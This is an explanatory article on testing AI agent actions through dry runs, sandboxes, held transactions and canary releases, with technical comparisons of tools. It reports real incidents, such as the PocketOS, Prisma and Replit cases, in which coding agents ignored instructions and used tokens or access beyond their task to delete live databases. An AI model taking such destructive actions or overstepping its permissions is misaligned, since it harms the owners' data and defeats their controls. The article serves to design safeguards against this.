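# Sandboxed first runs and canary releases for testing what an AI agent does

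## What sandboxed first runs and canaries are

An AI agent that handles a company's invoices sends a database command to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database carries out the command and returns a success message. But a trigger, a rule the database runs automatically whenever a certain table changes, has also added a notification that nobody requested.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through this case because no ordinary safeguard catches it. The agent had permission to send the command, the command named the right record, and no error came back. Even a person who reread the invoice afterwards would find it correct, because the stray notification is in another table.

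Software engineers have two established ways to test a change before it affects the whole system. They run it first in an isolated copy (a sandboxed first run), or they apply it first to a small part of the live system (a canary release). Both practices are older than AI agents but apply to them too, since an agent can edit files, change databases and send messages before anyone has looked at the result. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, links the risk to the autonomy that makes agents useful, because an agent with less human oversight has more room to misread what the user wants. The stakes vary widely, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage.

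### Agents, tool calls and effects

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools in several steps. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". The model only produces text. The scaffolding turns some of that text into tool calls, each of which is one request to a program or service, such as a database command or an email. It then returns the result to the model, which writes its next step.

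Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Cordon* that most current agent software treats each of these requests as an independent operation. The software checks or approves the request, runs the tool directly on the real system, and loads the result into the agent's memory, so the change has already happened by the time anyone can read the result.

An effect is a change that a tool call leaves behind, in stored data or in the outside world. The single command on invoice 4711 had two effects, and a command that only reads data has none. A requested change can also fail to appear, or appear with the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues add the case of a payment request whose reply gets lost. The payment may have gone through, so an agent that tries again may pay twice. The presence or absence of a success message is therefore weak evidence about a call's effects.

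Some harmful effects come from a series of calls rather than any one of them. Chen and colleagues describe an agent diagnosing an outage. It reads application logs that contain an API key (a password that programs use), runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on the repair, and prepares a message to the staff on call. Each step is routine, but together they move material from a log containing a secret into an outgoing message. So the "action" to test may be one command or a whole task made of many.

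### The loop that both practices share

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an action can run without changing the live system. Chen and colleagues point out that isolation protects the machine but does not determine which results should go on to the real workspace or which outgoing messages should be sent. A sandboxed first run adds an inspection step, in which a person or a program examines the action's effects in the sandbox before anything reaches the live system.

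A canary is the small part of a live system that receives a change first. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook for engineers who keep large services running, defines canarying as deploying a change to only part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. Engineers compare the canary with the part of the system that has not received the change, which they call the control group.

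In either setting, somebody lets the change act within limits, observes what it does, and decides whether to commit it or roll it back. Committing makes a trial's effects permanent or visible outside, while rollback restores the state that existed before the action. Rollback works well enough for a file or a database row, but an email can't be unsent. The only remedy then is a compensating action, which offsets the original one, as a refund does after a wrong charge. Zhang and colleagues require fresh approval for compensating actions, which seems right, since a refund can go wrong too. The system that Chen and colleagues built, also called Cordon, avoids the need for compensation where it can by holding outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until the decision and dropping them if the change is rejected.

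Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch, software that checks the changes an agent's command makes against a list of approved changes. For invoice 4711, the application that owns the task writes this list before anything runs. The list has one change, the status going from pending to paid, and no additions to the notifications table. The agent's command then runs inside a database transaction that EffectMatch keeps open. Triggers on the tables log every write, including writes that other triggers cause. The log shows two writes, but the application approved only one, so EffectMatch rolls both back. The invoice is still pending, the notifications table is still empty, and the tasks waiting for the payment do not start. The agent supplies neither the list nor the log, because comparing two of its own statements would not prove what the command did.

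In Google's simplest example of a canary, engineers send a small share of requests to a new release and compare its error rate with that of a control group. If the canary's rate is too far from the control's, they pause and roll back, or ask a person to investigate. If the rates are similar, they extend the release to more of the system. They often do this in several steps with a check between them, which is called a staged rollout.

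### Origins

The held transaction is ordinary database practice. A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all, and the database can discard the whole group at any point before the commit. If the program that opened the transaction crashes, the database discards the unfinished changes when the connection ends. Uncommitted changes are therefore undone by default, whereas a canary change stays in place and keeps affecting whoever uses that part of the system unless somebody has arranged to remove it.

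The term "canary" comes from coal mines. In the 1890s the British Home Office commissioned the physiologist John Scott Haldane to investigate mining disasters, including an explosion at Tylorstown in 1896 that killed 57 men and boys. *The Haldane apparatus* (Raina and Mani, 2026) recounts that most of the victims survived the blast but died of carbon monoxide, which has no smell and does not put out a lamp. Haldane's research showed that small animals fall ill from the gas sooner than people do because their metabolism is faster.

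Haldane first chose mice. *Progress in State Medicine*, an early medical review, records that "Dr. Haldane's mouse test" greatly helped the parties who explored the Snaefell mine after a disaster there, and that rats took twice as long as mice to react. Birds first appeared in Haldane's published work in the early twentieth century, according to Mental Floss' *The Dark History Behind the Phrase ‘Canary in the Coal Mine’*, which also reports that some miners had kept canaries long before him. Software engineering accounts that date his proposal to 1913 are too late, since a British law of 1911 already required two or more small birds at every mine with at least 100 underground workers. Miners rarely took canaries down on ordinary shifts, and CIM Magazine's *Who brought the canary into the coal mine* describes the birds mainly as equipment for rescue crews after an explosion. The British government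 announced in December 1986 that electronic detectors would replace them, according to Nautilus' *When Canaries Actually Worked in Coal Mines* (2025).

The metaphor fits software only in part. A canary in a live service receives real requests, just as the bird breathed the same air as the miners. But the bird was useful because it was more sensitive than a man, while a faulty release fails on a canary server at about the same rate as it would anywhere else. The server is useful because few people depend on it and because it runs beside a control group, which the mine did not have. "Canary" also names some unrelated things, including marker strings that researchers plant in datasets, values that guard a program's memory against overflow, and decoy credentials that expose an intruder.

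### A copy without consequences, or the real system with a few

An agent's actions in a sandbox have no real consequences as long as its isolation holds, but the sandbox is only a copy of the real system. A canary runs in the real system, where it allows a small number of real consequences. Most decisions about how to test an agent's work involve this tradeoff between safety and realism.

Google gives two reasons for using canaries. Test environments are never quite identical to production (the live system that serves users), and tests do not cover every case that users will produce. Some defects therefore show up only under real traffic. Invoice 4711 illustrates the first reason. If an engineer copies the invoice table into a sandbox without the trigger, the trial will look perfect, with one command and one change, and the engineer will discover the notification only later, in the live database.

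Making the copy more faithful also makes it more dangerous. Google warns that a billing system tested with artificial requests might contact card providers, who would then charge actual customers. Engineers can prevent this by switching off the payment path, but then the test no longer covers payments. Similarly, an agent's first run in a sandbox does not test any outside connection that the builder cuts or fakes, and those connections are often where the worst effects would occur.

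A canary has none of these missing parts because it handles real traffic, but its failures therefore affect real users. In an example from Google, a new release that fails 20% of its requests raises the overall failure rate by only one percentage point if it receives 5% of traffic. Google notes in a footnote that this calculation covers availability and doesn't account for incidents such as a data leak. A failed page load delays a user by a few seconds, so exposing fewer users to it is a real gain. Limiting an agent to one customer in twenty helps much less if it mails a confidential file to the wrong customer.

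The held transaction fits neither description exactly. The agent's command runs in the live database, with its real data and triggers, but nothing becomes permanent before the decision to commit or roll back. For effects that stay inside one database, this comes close to combining the advantages of both methods. However, EffectMatch locks the affected tables from before its first reading until the commit or rollback, so other programs may have to wait to change them. A database also can't undo effects that have already left it, so Zhang and colleagues designed EffectMatch not to run a command if it finds a route out of the database that it can neither observe nor block.

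### Trying an action and trying a version

Testing an agent before letting it act freely can mean trying a single action, such as updating invoice 4711. It can also mean trying a new version of the agent, with a different model, a rewritten prompt (the model's standing instructions) or a different set of tools.

A tester can check an action by stating beforehand what should change and comparing that with what did change. The result applies only to that action in that state of the world. If the company blocks the vendor after someone has approved the payment, the approval is out of date, even though the command is the same. EffectMatch therefore ties each approval to the current state of the task and accepts it only once.

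No such list can exist for a new version, because most of the tasks it will carry out have not come up yet. Engineers test it over many tasks, measuring how often it finishes them, how often it makes errors or changes nobody asked for, and whether it does worse than the version already in use. They developed canarying for this purpose. Google reports that pushes of new programs or configuration trigger a majority of its incidents, and a rewritten prompt resembles a configuration change because a few lines of text can alter everything the system does.

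Sandboxed runs and canaries can each test either a single action or a version of an agent. A new price rule for 40,000 products can go to 400 of them first, which makes those 400 a canary for one action, though an action such as paying a single invoice can't be divided this way. A version can also work through a set of tasks in a sandbox before it meets a real user. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they tested EffectMatch. Three agent configurations each attempted the same six business tasks in local simulators, three times with EffectMatch and three times without, for a total of 108 runs. The repetition matters because each run produced its own sequence of tool calls.

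An agent needs to pass both kinds of test. A version that does well on 99 tasks in 100 can still make a wrong bank transfer on the hundredth, and only a check on that action will stop it. But checks on single actions won't show that a new version gives up on difficult tasks more often than the old one, because giving up leaves no wrong effects to inspect. Somebody can see that decline only by comparing the two versions over many tasks.

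## Choosing where an agent's action runs first

An agent's action can run first in any of four places, listed here from least to most like real use. In a dry run, a program reports what the action would change but changes nothing. In a sandbox copy, the action runs on duplicated data. A held change runs on the live system but stays provisional until somebody commits it, as in an open database transaction. In a small live slice, the action takes full effect on a few real records.

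Some held changes take effect only if someone approves them, while others take effect unless someone cancels them. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes both kinds at Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and data. With "staged changes", a user can add a service or remove a database, then review the list of changes and discard any of them. Nothing takes effect until the user deploys the list. When a user deletes a project from Railway's dashboard, however, Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and carries it out unless the user cancels. If the only reviewer is on holiday that week, the staged changes stay undeployed, but the scheduled deletion goes ahead and destroys the data.

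### What a dry run computes

HashiCorp's tool Terraform creates and changes cloud servers, databases and networks to match a written configuration. Its `plan` command is a dry run. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of existing resources, compares it with the configuration, and proposes the actions that would make the two match. If an agent has removed a database from the configuration file, the plan lists a deletion, and a reviewer can stop it before it happens.

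Terraform calculates the plan without asking the cloud provider to create anything, so some values don't exist yet. In an example from HashiCorp, the plan for a new resource shows the settings the engineer chose, but lists its identifier as "known after apply". It may also take the real run to discover that the provider will refuse the request, perhaps because the account has reached its limit on servers.

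Someone else may also change the system between the plan and the real run, so HashiCorp advises engineers to check the final plan again before applying it. Engineers can also save a plan to a file and apply that file. Without a saved file, Terraform computes a new plan when it applies the changes, so an agent could get approval for one list of changes and then carry out another. The saved file needs protection because it holds any passwords in the plan as readable text. Reviewers should also look out for an option that skips reading the current state, which makes planning faster but can produce a wrong plan.

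Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, offers a dry run that goes further. Every change to a Kubernetes system is sent as a request to a central server. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes how that server handles a request marked as a dry run. The server fills in default values, checks that the request is valid, and passes it through admission controllers, which are programs that can reject or alter a request. It then returns the finished object without storing it. The command `kubectl diff` shows how that object differs from the live one.

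An older kind of dry run runs entirely on the engineer's machine, so it misses the server's checks and changes. For invoice 4711, that would be like reading the database command without knowing about the trigger. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, kept this local mode as the default so that old scripts would keep working. Anyone who tells an agent to "do a dry run first" should therefore specify the server mode.

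Even a server-side dry run can differ from the real run. Kubernetes leaves the new object's unique identifier empty, because the real run would generate a different one. Some admission controllers call outside programs, which might send a message or write a record of their own. The server rejects a dry run if it would have to call a program that hasn't declared support for dry runs, but the engineer who wrote the declaration may have got it wrong. The largest difference is that a dry run never starts the program being deployed. Kubernetes does that only after storing the request, so a dry run can accept a program that crashes as soon as it starts.

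### A planning command that emptied a live database

Not every planning command is a dry run. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), dated 28 July, covers a developer's report that a Claude Opus 5 agent reset the live database of a personal project while repairing its schema (the structure of its tables). The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares versions of a schema.

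Will Madden's Prisma blog post *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) explains how such a command can destroy data. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all earlier schema changes in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. They empty it at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the developer has to supply an address. In this case, the agent supplied the address of the live database.

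Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of schema changes. Nearly 130 entries about software tools were lost, along with users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the outdated set did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

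The account of the session comes only from one developer's Reddit post. Madden's explanation of the mechanism is more reliable because he is describing a hazard in his own company's product, although he is also promoting a new version that needs no shadow database. The reason the agent entered the wrong address is unknown. Whatever the reason, a read-only login to the live database would have stopped the command, and it is sensible to require one for any planning command an agent runs.

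### Four questions that decide the choice

A dry run usually takes little time, so it is worth doing wherever the tool offers a trustworthy one. Choosing among the other three places depends on four questions.

If someone can undo an action's effect quickly and easily, a small part of the live system is a reasonable place to run it first. If not, the action should run in a copy of the system or be held as a pending change.

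Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made and had Claude classify each one from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. It also classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%.

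These figures cover only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic could not separate real work from tests. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, and an agent that edits the same file thirty times adds thirty calls to the total. Even if few calls are irreversible, many tasks may include one. If irreversible calls fell at random, a 100-call task would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the share of tasks lower, but a sample of single calls isn't enough to measure how much lower.

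**Can the affected system be copied?** Engineers can copy a database or a folder of files, but they can't copy a bank or a customer's inbox. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that will copy a customer's live database and try a schema change on the copy. He promises "certainty" about whether the change is safe, which is too strong because the test covers only the data in the copy. Customers may add a record the next day that breaks the change.

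**Can the job be divided into parts?** If it can't, the agent can't run it on a live slice first, so any mistake has to be found in the copy or the held change. For example, removing a column from a database table can't be divided because it affects every row at once.

**How soon would harm show?** A broken web page produces errors within minutes, but a wrong figure in a tax record may go unnoticed until an auditor reads it. This delay determines how long to watch a small live release before expanding it. It also affects the first question, about whether the action can be undone, because the option to undo must still be open when the harm appears. For example, a 48-hour grace period doesn't help if a customer complains in the third week.

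### Closing 40,000 dormant accounts

Suppose a company asks an agent to close 40,000 customer accounts that nobody has used for two years, and to email each owner. The company can restore a deleted account from a backup with some effort. It can't unsend an email, but it can hold the messages in a queue before they go out. It can test the agent on a copy of the database, but that won't show how the owners will respond. The company can split the job by account, but mistakes will show only when owners complain, which may take weeks.

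The agent should therefore start on a copy. Before deleting anything, it can list the matching accounts. If the list has 46,000 names instead of 40,000, somebody has defined "dormant" wrongly. Running all the deletions on the copy then shows whether closing an account also removes something else, such as invoices the company has to keep. The queued emails show whether each owner would get one message with the right name.

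But the copy can't show that some customers depend on an account they never log in to. A customer might have stored family photographs there and assume they are safe. Only the owners know this, so the agent next closes 400 real accounts, chosen at random, and emails their owners. The company then waits for as long as complaints usually take to arrive. If few come, and none points to a fault in the selection, the agent closes the other 39,600. A trial of 400 should expose a common mistake but could easily miss a rare one.

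Before it starts, the company can also make the deletions reversible for 90 days by having the agent disable each account and leave its data in place. An owner who writes in the third week can then get everything back, and the emails are the only part that can't be undone.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

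Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for rehearsing changes away from the live system. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It used an API token that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the live volume, along with the backups Railway kept on it, in a single call that took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

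The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of why it made the call, since a model can write a plausible explanation whatever the actual cause.

Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the call but not about the tokens or the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane believed that the recent backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen.

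Their accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they wrote at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane reported that Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back. Techzine reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, which matches Crane's first post and may describe the situation before Railway recovered the data. Even by Railway's account, rental firms spent a weekend without three months of reservations.

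The first of the four questions, whether the action can be undone, would have caught this, because PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. The answer also needed testing, because Crane thought he had recent backups, and only trying to restore one to a separate place would have shown whether they could survive the loss of the volume. The fourth question would have given false comfort, because the harm showed almost at once but only after the deletion had finished.

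Nobody asked any of these questions, because nobody had planned a deletion. The task was already in a rehearsal environment, and the agent chose the action itself. A check that depends on a person foreseeing the dangerous step would have failed here, so the system that receives the call has to do the checking. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, so the same call would now be held before taking effect.

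### When every answer is unfavourable

Some actions, such as a first payment to a new supplier, do badly on all four questions. The company may never get the money back, and it can't copy the bank or split the payment. If the account number belongs to a fraudster, the company may find out only when the real supplier asks for its money a month later.

The safest response is to narrow the agent's permissions so it can prepare the payment but not send it. Instructions are a poor substitute, as PocketOS found. Warnings are also a poor substitute because a tool's error message often includes the option that overrides it, and Madden points out that an agent trying to finish its task may use that option. He also concedes that no database tool can stop a program that has the database's password from connecting directly, so the agent should not have the password.

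If the agent must be able to start the action, a person should approve it through a channel the agent can't use. Crane suggests a text message, an email, or making the person type the name of the volume. The approval should cover a specific list of effects. In Prisma 8, for example, accepting a destructive change to a development database permits only the deletions in the current plan, whereas an older option allowed any data loss that followed.

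Companies should save approval requests for the few actions that need them, because people stop reading them. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting helps when a long task is going wrong, but a deletion that took nine seconds was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

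Approval also fails if the person can't tell a right action from a wrong one by looking at it. An accountant who sees only a name and an account number can't spot the fraudster. In that case the company should not automate the payment. The agent can collect the invoice and the contract, and the accountant can call the supplier on a number the company already has before paying.

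## Building the sandbox for a first run

The agent that deleted PocketOS's live data was working in an environment with its own data, but it could also reach a token for the live system. A sandbox therefore needs more than separate data. Its builder has to copy the files, running programs and databases that the agent should be free to change, and replace or cut off the credentials and network connections that lead outside.

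### What to copy and what to cut off

Agents change more files than the ones they open and edit. A single command that installs a software package can write hundreds of files in unmonitored folders. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, point out that the coding agent Claude Code takes snapshots of individual files, which miss these changes. If a sandbox leaves out a folder, changes there survive the rollback and carry over into the next trial.

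Programs the agent starts, such as a test runner or a small web server, can keep running after the trial ends. A leftover server may still write to files after somebody has restored them. If two trials run side by side without separation, one can shut down the other's programs. Linux can stop a group of programs together, but Wang and Zheng note that a program can leave its group, so the builder needs a stronger boundary.

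A separate database for the sandbox is easy to forget because the application works just as well without one. In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds web applications from written descriptions, had direct access to the live database during development. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, an account by the customer SaaStr, describes how the agent ran destructive commands on real business data after some queries came back empty. SaaStr had never imagined that the development and live databases were the same.

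Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit then gave new applications a separate development database, and that developers had to move changes into the live one by hand. According to Replit's *Development and production*, a variable called `DATABASE_URL` now holds the development database's address in the agent's sessions and the live database's address in the published application. The same code can therefore run in both places. But the protection fails if the agent gets a working login for the live database elsewhere, such as from an old configuration file in the project.

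Copying a project folder into the sandbox also copies every password in it, and an agent could use those passwords to reach the real systems. The builder should remove them from the copy and issue new ones that work only on the sandbox's own databases and accounts.

Network access needs a similar decision, because a rollback can't recall a request that has already been sent. Blocking everything is safest, but an agent often has to download packages and may have to contact the model that runs it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes package downloads, which an agent can harmlessly repeat after a rollback, from writes to a remote database, which need cooperation from the remote system. A sensible default is to allow a short list of repeatable requests and block or hold the rest, which also helps against an agent that tries to escape the sandbox.

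Most builders start from a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs that has its own files, process list and network settings but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which makes it slower to start but harder to break out of. With either one, the builder still has to decide which passwords and connections the agent gets.

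### Copy-on-write

Copying everything for every trial would be slow and fill the disk. Copy-on-write avoids this because each copy shares the original's data and stores only the differences.

Turso, a database company, documents how AgentFS, its file system for agents, stores an agent's changes in a layer separate from the original files. Suppose an agent works on a folder of 1,000 files that take up 2 GB. When the agent reads `prices.csv`, AgentFS finds no changed version and reads the original. When the agent edits a price, AgentFS copies that 20 KB file into the layer and edits the copy. When the agent deletes `old.csv`, AgentFS adds a marker to the layer that hides the file from the agent but leaves the original in place. The trial uses little more than 20 KB of extra storage, so ten such trials would use about 200 KB, compared with 20 GB for ten full copies.

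The layer also makes the trial easier to inspect. It contains one edited file and one deletion marker, so the reviewer doesn't have to compare two folders of 1,000 files to find out what the agent did.

Wang and Zheng built a file system of this kind, BranchFS, and timed it on a machine with a laptop processor. Creating a copy took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes took 0.3 milliseconds, and committing 1 MB took 2.1. Read speed through the extra layer was 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 without it, though a faster mode for unchanged files recovered most of the lost speed. The added time will rarely matter for an agent that waits between a tenth of a second and ten seconds for each answer from its model.

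BranchFS copies a whole file the first time the agent changes any of it. This works for source code but is a poor fit for a database, which may keep a large table in one file. Systems that copy small blocks handle databases better. fn2's *Forking Postgres in 300ms* describes copying a Postgres database in about 300 milliseconds. Nine copies running at once took up 454 MB, or about 50 MB each.

Some database hosts can also copy a database as it was at an earlier time. Neon, which hosted databases for Replit's agent, describes how a user could preview an application as it stood three days earlier. To create the preview, Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database from the exact time of the saved checkpoint. Neon typically kept up to seven days of history. A company could use the same feature to rerun an agent's task on the data as it was before something went wrong.

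### Branch contexts

Copies that use few resources make it practical to try several solutions at once. Wang and Zheng propose a "branch context" for this, an isolated environment with its own layer of file changes and its own group of processes.

Suppose an agent has thought of three ways to fix a bug. The system first freezes the project folder so that nobody can change it during the trials. It then creates three branches of the folder, and the agent tries one repair in each. No branch can read or alter another's changes. The system commits the first branch to pass its tests by applying that branch's deletions and changed files to the original folder. It then invalidates the other two branches, because they started from a version that is now out of date and committing one could overwrite the winning repair. A branch can also have its own branches, which commit only to their immediate parent.

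Freezing the origin removes the need to merge conflicting changes. This suits a workspace that only one agent uses, but a company can't stop taking payments while an agent experiments with a copy of the invoice database. The live database keeps changing after the copy is made, so before the agent's changes are committed, somebody has to check that the records it relied on are still the same.

The first-commit-wins rule also favors the fastest candidate. A repair that gets the tests to pass by removing the broken feature may well finish before a proper fix. Wang and Zheng's programming library can instead run all the candidates, score them and commit the best. Testing a single risky action needs only one branch, which the system commits or discards.

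BranchFS implements the file half of the design. The process half is a proposed Linux system call, `branch()`, that Wang and Zheng had not yet built. With BranchFS, if the folder contains a link to an absolute path outside the branch, an agent that writes through the link changes the real file. Builders should look for such links before the first run.

### Restoring files and running programs together

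A checkpoint is a saved state of the sandbox that you can restore later. The simplest kind saves only the files, which causes problems if a program keeps running during the restore.

An agent might load a list of 500 customers from a file into a Python session, delete 100 of them by mistake and save the list. The file and the program's memory now both hold 400. If somebody restores only the file, the program still has 400 customers in memory, and its next save will remove the 100 again, even though the agent has issued no new command to delete them. Restoring only the program causes the opposite problem, because its memory then refers to files that have since changed.

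Dong and colleagues found this weakness in widely used coding agents. SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the project's files with Git, a tool that tracks versions of source code, but do not restore the running process. To recover the process, the system has to start again and repeat every earlier command.

Replit's users face the same mismatch on a larger scale. Replit's *Data recovery* describes checkpoints for the development database. Users can restore the live database to a chosen moment, within the past seven days on the Core plan. Replit warns that this does not restore the application. New code may then run on old tables until somebody rolls back the code too.

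DeltaBox saves files and processes together, between the agent's actions, when no command is half finished. For the files, it freezes the current layer of changes and places an empty one on top. For the process, it duplicates the running program and suspends the duplicate. This again uses copy-on-write, so the duplicate shares the program's memory and takes up extra space only for the parts that later change. To go back, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches to the earlier file layers and runs a new copy of the suspended duplicate. It also writes the process to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the suspended duplicate to free memory.

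The method works because little changes from one step to the next. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Recovers running programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the directory | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | No |
| Saving and restarting a Docker container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | No |
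| Copying the directory and repeating the commands | 0.31 s | 14.2 s | Yes, by running them again |
| E2B, a sandbox service based on virtual machines | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.0019 s | Yes |

The first two rows are general ranges that Dong and colleagues give for plain directory copying and for Docker, the best-known container software. The other three are averages from their own tests, in which an agent searched for fixes to real software bugs. Copying files accounted for only 4% of the 14.2-second restore. Restarting the agent and repeating its commands took the rest, so a faster disk would have saved little time.

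DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for its model, so the 11 milliseconds cause no delay. The gain depends on how often an agent backtracks. An average search in these tests saved about 26 times and restored about 28 times, adding roughly 40 seconds of waiting with E2B and a twentieth of a second with DeltaBox. A company that wants to try one database change before applying it would not notice a one-second snapshot, so an ordinary virtual machine would be enough.

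DeltaBox's developers ran these comparisons on their own server. Inside one virtual machine, DeltaBox restores only the task's project folder and the agent's process. Parallel branches share any files outside that folder, and a rollback doesn't undo changes to them.

Tests leave temporary files that would end up among the changes awaiting approval. Because its restores are fast, DeltaBox can save the state before the tests, record the result and then restore the saved state, so the reviewer has only the agent's own changes to read.

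### Wrapping each command in a snapshot

A builder can get part of this protection with a much simpler program. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) used a wrapper that sorts every command an agent issues into one of three classes. It runs safe commands, such as listing a folder, without further precautions and blocks destructive ones, such as erasing the whole disk. It treats everything else as uncertain, including commands that install packages or edit files in place.

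Before running an uncertain command, the wrapper copies the workspace. It then runs the command and checks the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. If the code indicates failure, the wrapper restores the copy. If it indicates success, the wrapper deletes the copy, which makes the changes permanent.

This catches an installation that fails halfway, but not a command that runs successfully and makes the wrong change, such as replacing a correct price with a wrong one. The wrapper can also misclassify a command that writes as one that only reads, which leaves it with no copy to restore. DeltaBox has an optional setting that also skips full checkpoints for commands that only read, but it still saves any file changes it finds, so a similar mistake there loses nothing.

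Yan tested the wrapper on ten scenarios, five with valid commands and five with errors, conflicts or destructive commands. The wrapper handled all 80 attempts correctly, 20 in each of four categories. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence), and 80 attempts drawn from ten scenarios aren't all independent. The agent ran on a model with about 26 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the 30-billion-parameter model in the DeltaBox tests. Yan reports that small models sometimes kept retrying a blocked command. A more capable agent might instead write a short script that does the same damage using code the wrapper doesn't recognise, and the experiment can't show whether the wrapper would handle that correctly.

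Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the wrapper and 6.51 seconds with it. The difference of 1.82 seconds is an overhead of about 39%, not the 14.5% that Yan reports. A percentage is misleading here anyway, because most of the delay comes from copying a 250 MB workspace and would be about the same for a command that takes a tenth of a second. Yan's test machine stored the workspace on ZFS, a file system with built-in copy-on-write snapshots. The prototype copied the files in full so that it would also run on machines without ZFS. Using the snapshots should remove most of the delay.

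### Where the copy differs from the real system

Even in a well-isolated sandbox, a test gives the wrong result if the sandbox's contents differ from the live system in a way that affects the action. The most common difference is in the data. According to Replit's documentation, a development database may hold test accounts, sample records or incomplete content. That is enough to show that a page loads, but not that an agent can safely close 40,000 accounts.

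A random sample of the real data is better, but like the trial on 400 accounts, it can miss rare cases. If 20 of those 40,000 accounts share an invoice with another customer, a 1% sample has about an 82% chance of containing none of them (0.99²⁰). Companies used to take samples partly because full copies were large and slow. Copy-on-write has made that less of a problem, so privacy is now the main reason to sample.

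Masking protects privacy by replacing names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones, but the invented values can be tidier than the real ones. If the masking program gives every customer a valid email address, the trial won't show what the agent does with customers whose email address is blank or shared with a spouse. A good masking program leaves blank fields blank, gives duplicate entries the same invented value, and replaces malformed entries with invented ones that are also malformed.

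For outside services, the builder can either leave out the connection or supply a stand-in. Without a connection, the agent receives an error and may take a different route than it would in real use. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes stand-ins that run real code on a real database or file, so a booking the agent makes in one step is still there in the next. But building a reliable set of these stand-ins takes a lot of manual work.

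*MCP-Persona* (2026) tested how closely such stand-ins can follow the originals. The researchers wrote substitutes for 14 tools of the workplace application Lark and compared them with 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. They first recreated the real service's state before each interaction, so that any difference would come from the tool's logic and not its data. On two measures of text similarity, the substitutes' replies scored roughly three times as high as those of a simpler baseline, which returned generic error messages where Lark gives specific codes. Agents use those codes to decide what to do next. But similar wording is weaker evidence that a substitute behaves like the original than the same change in the stored data would be, and 50 interactions with one company's product cover little of what agents use.

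### Tools simulated by a language model

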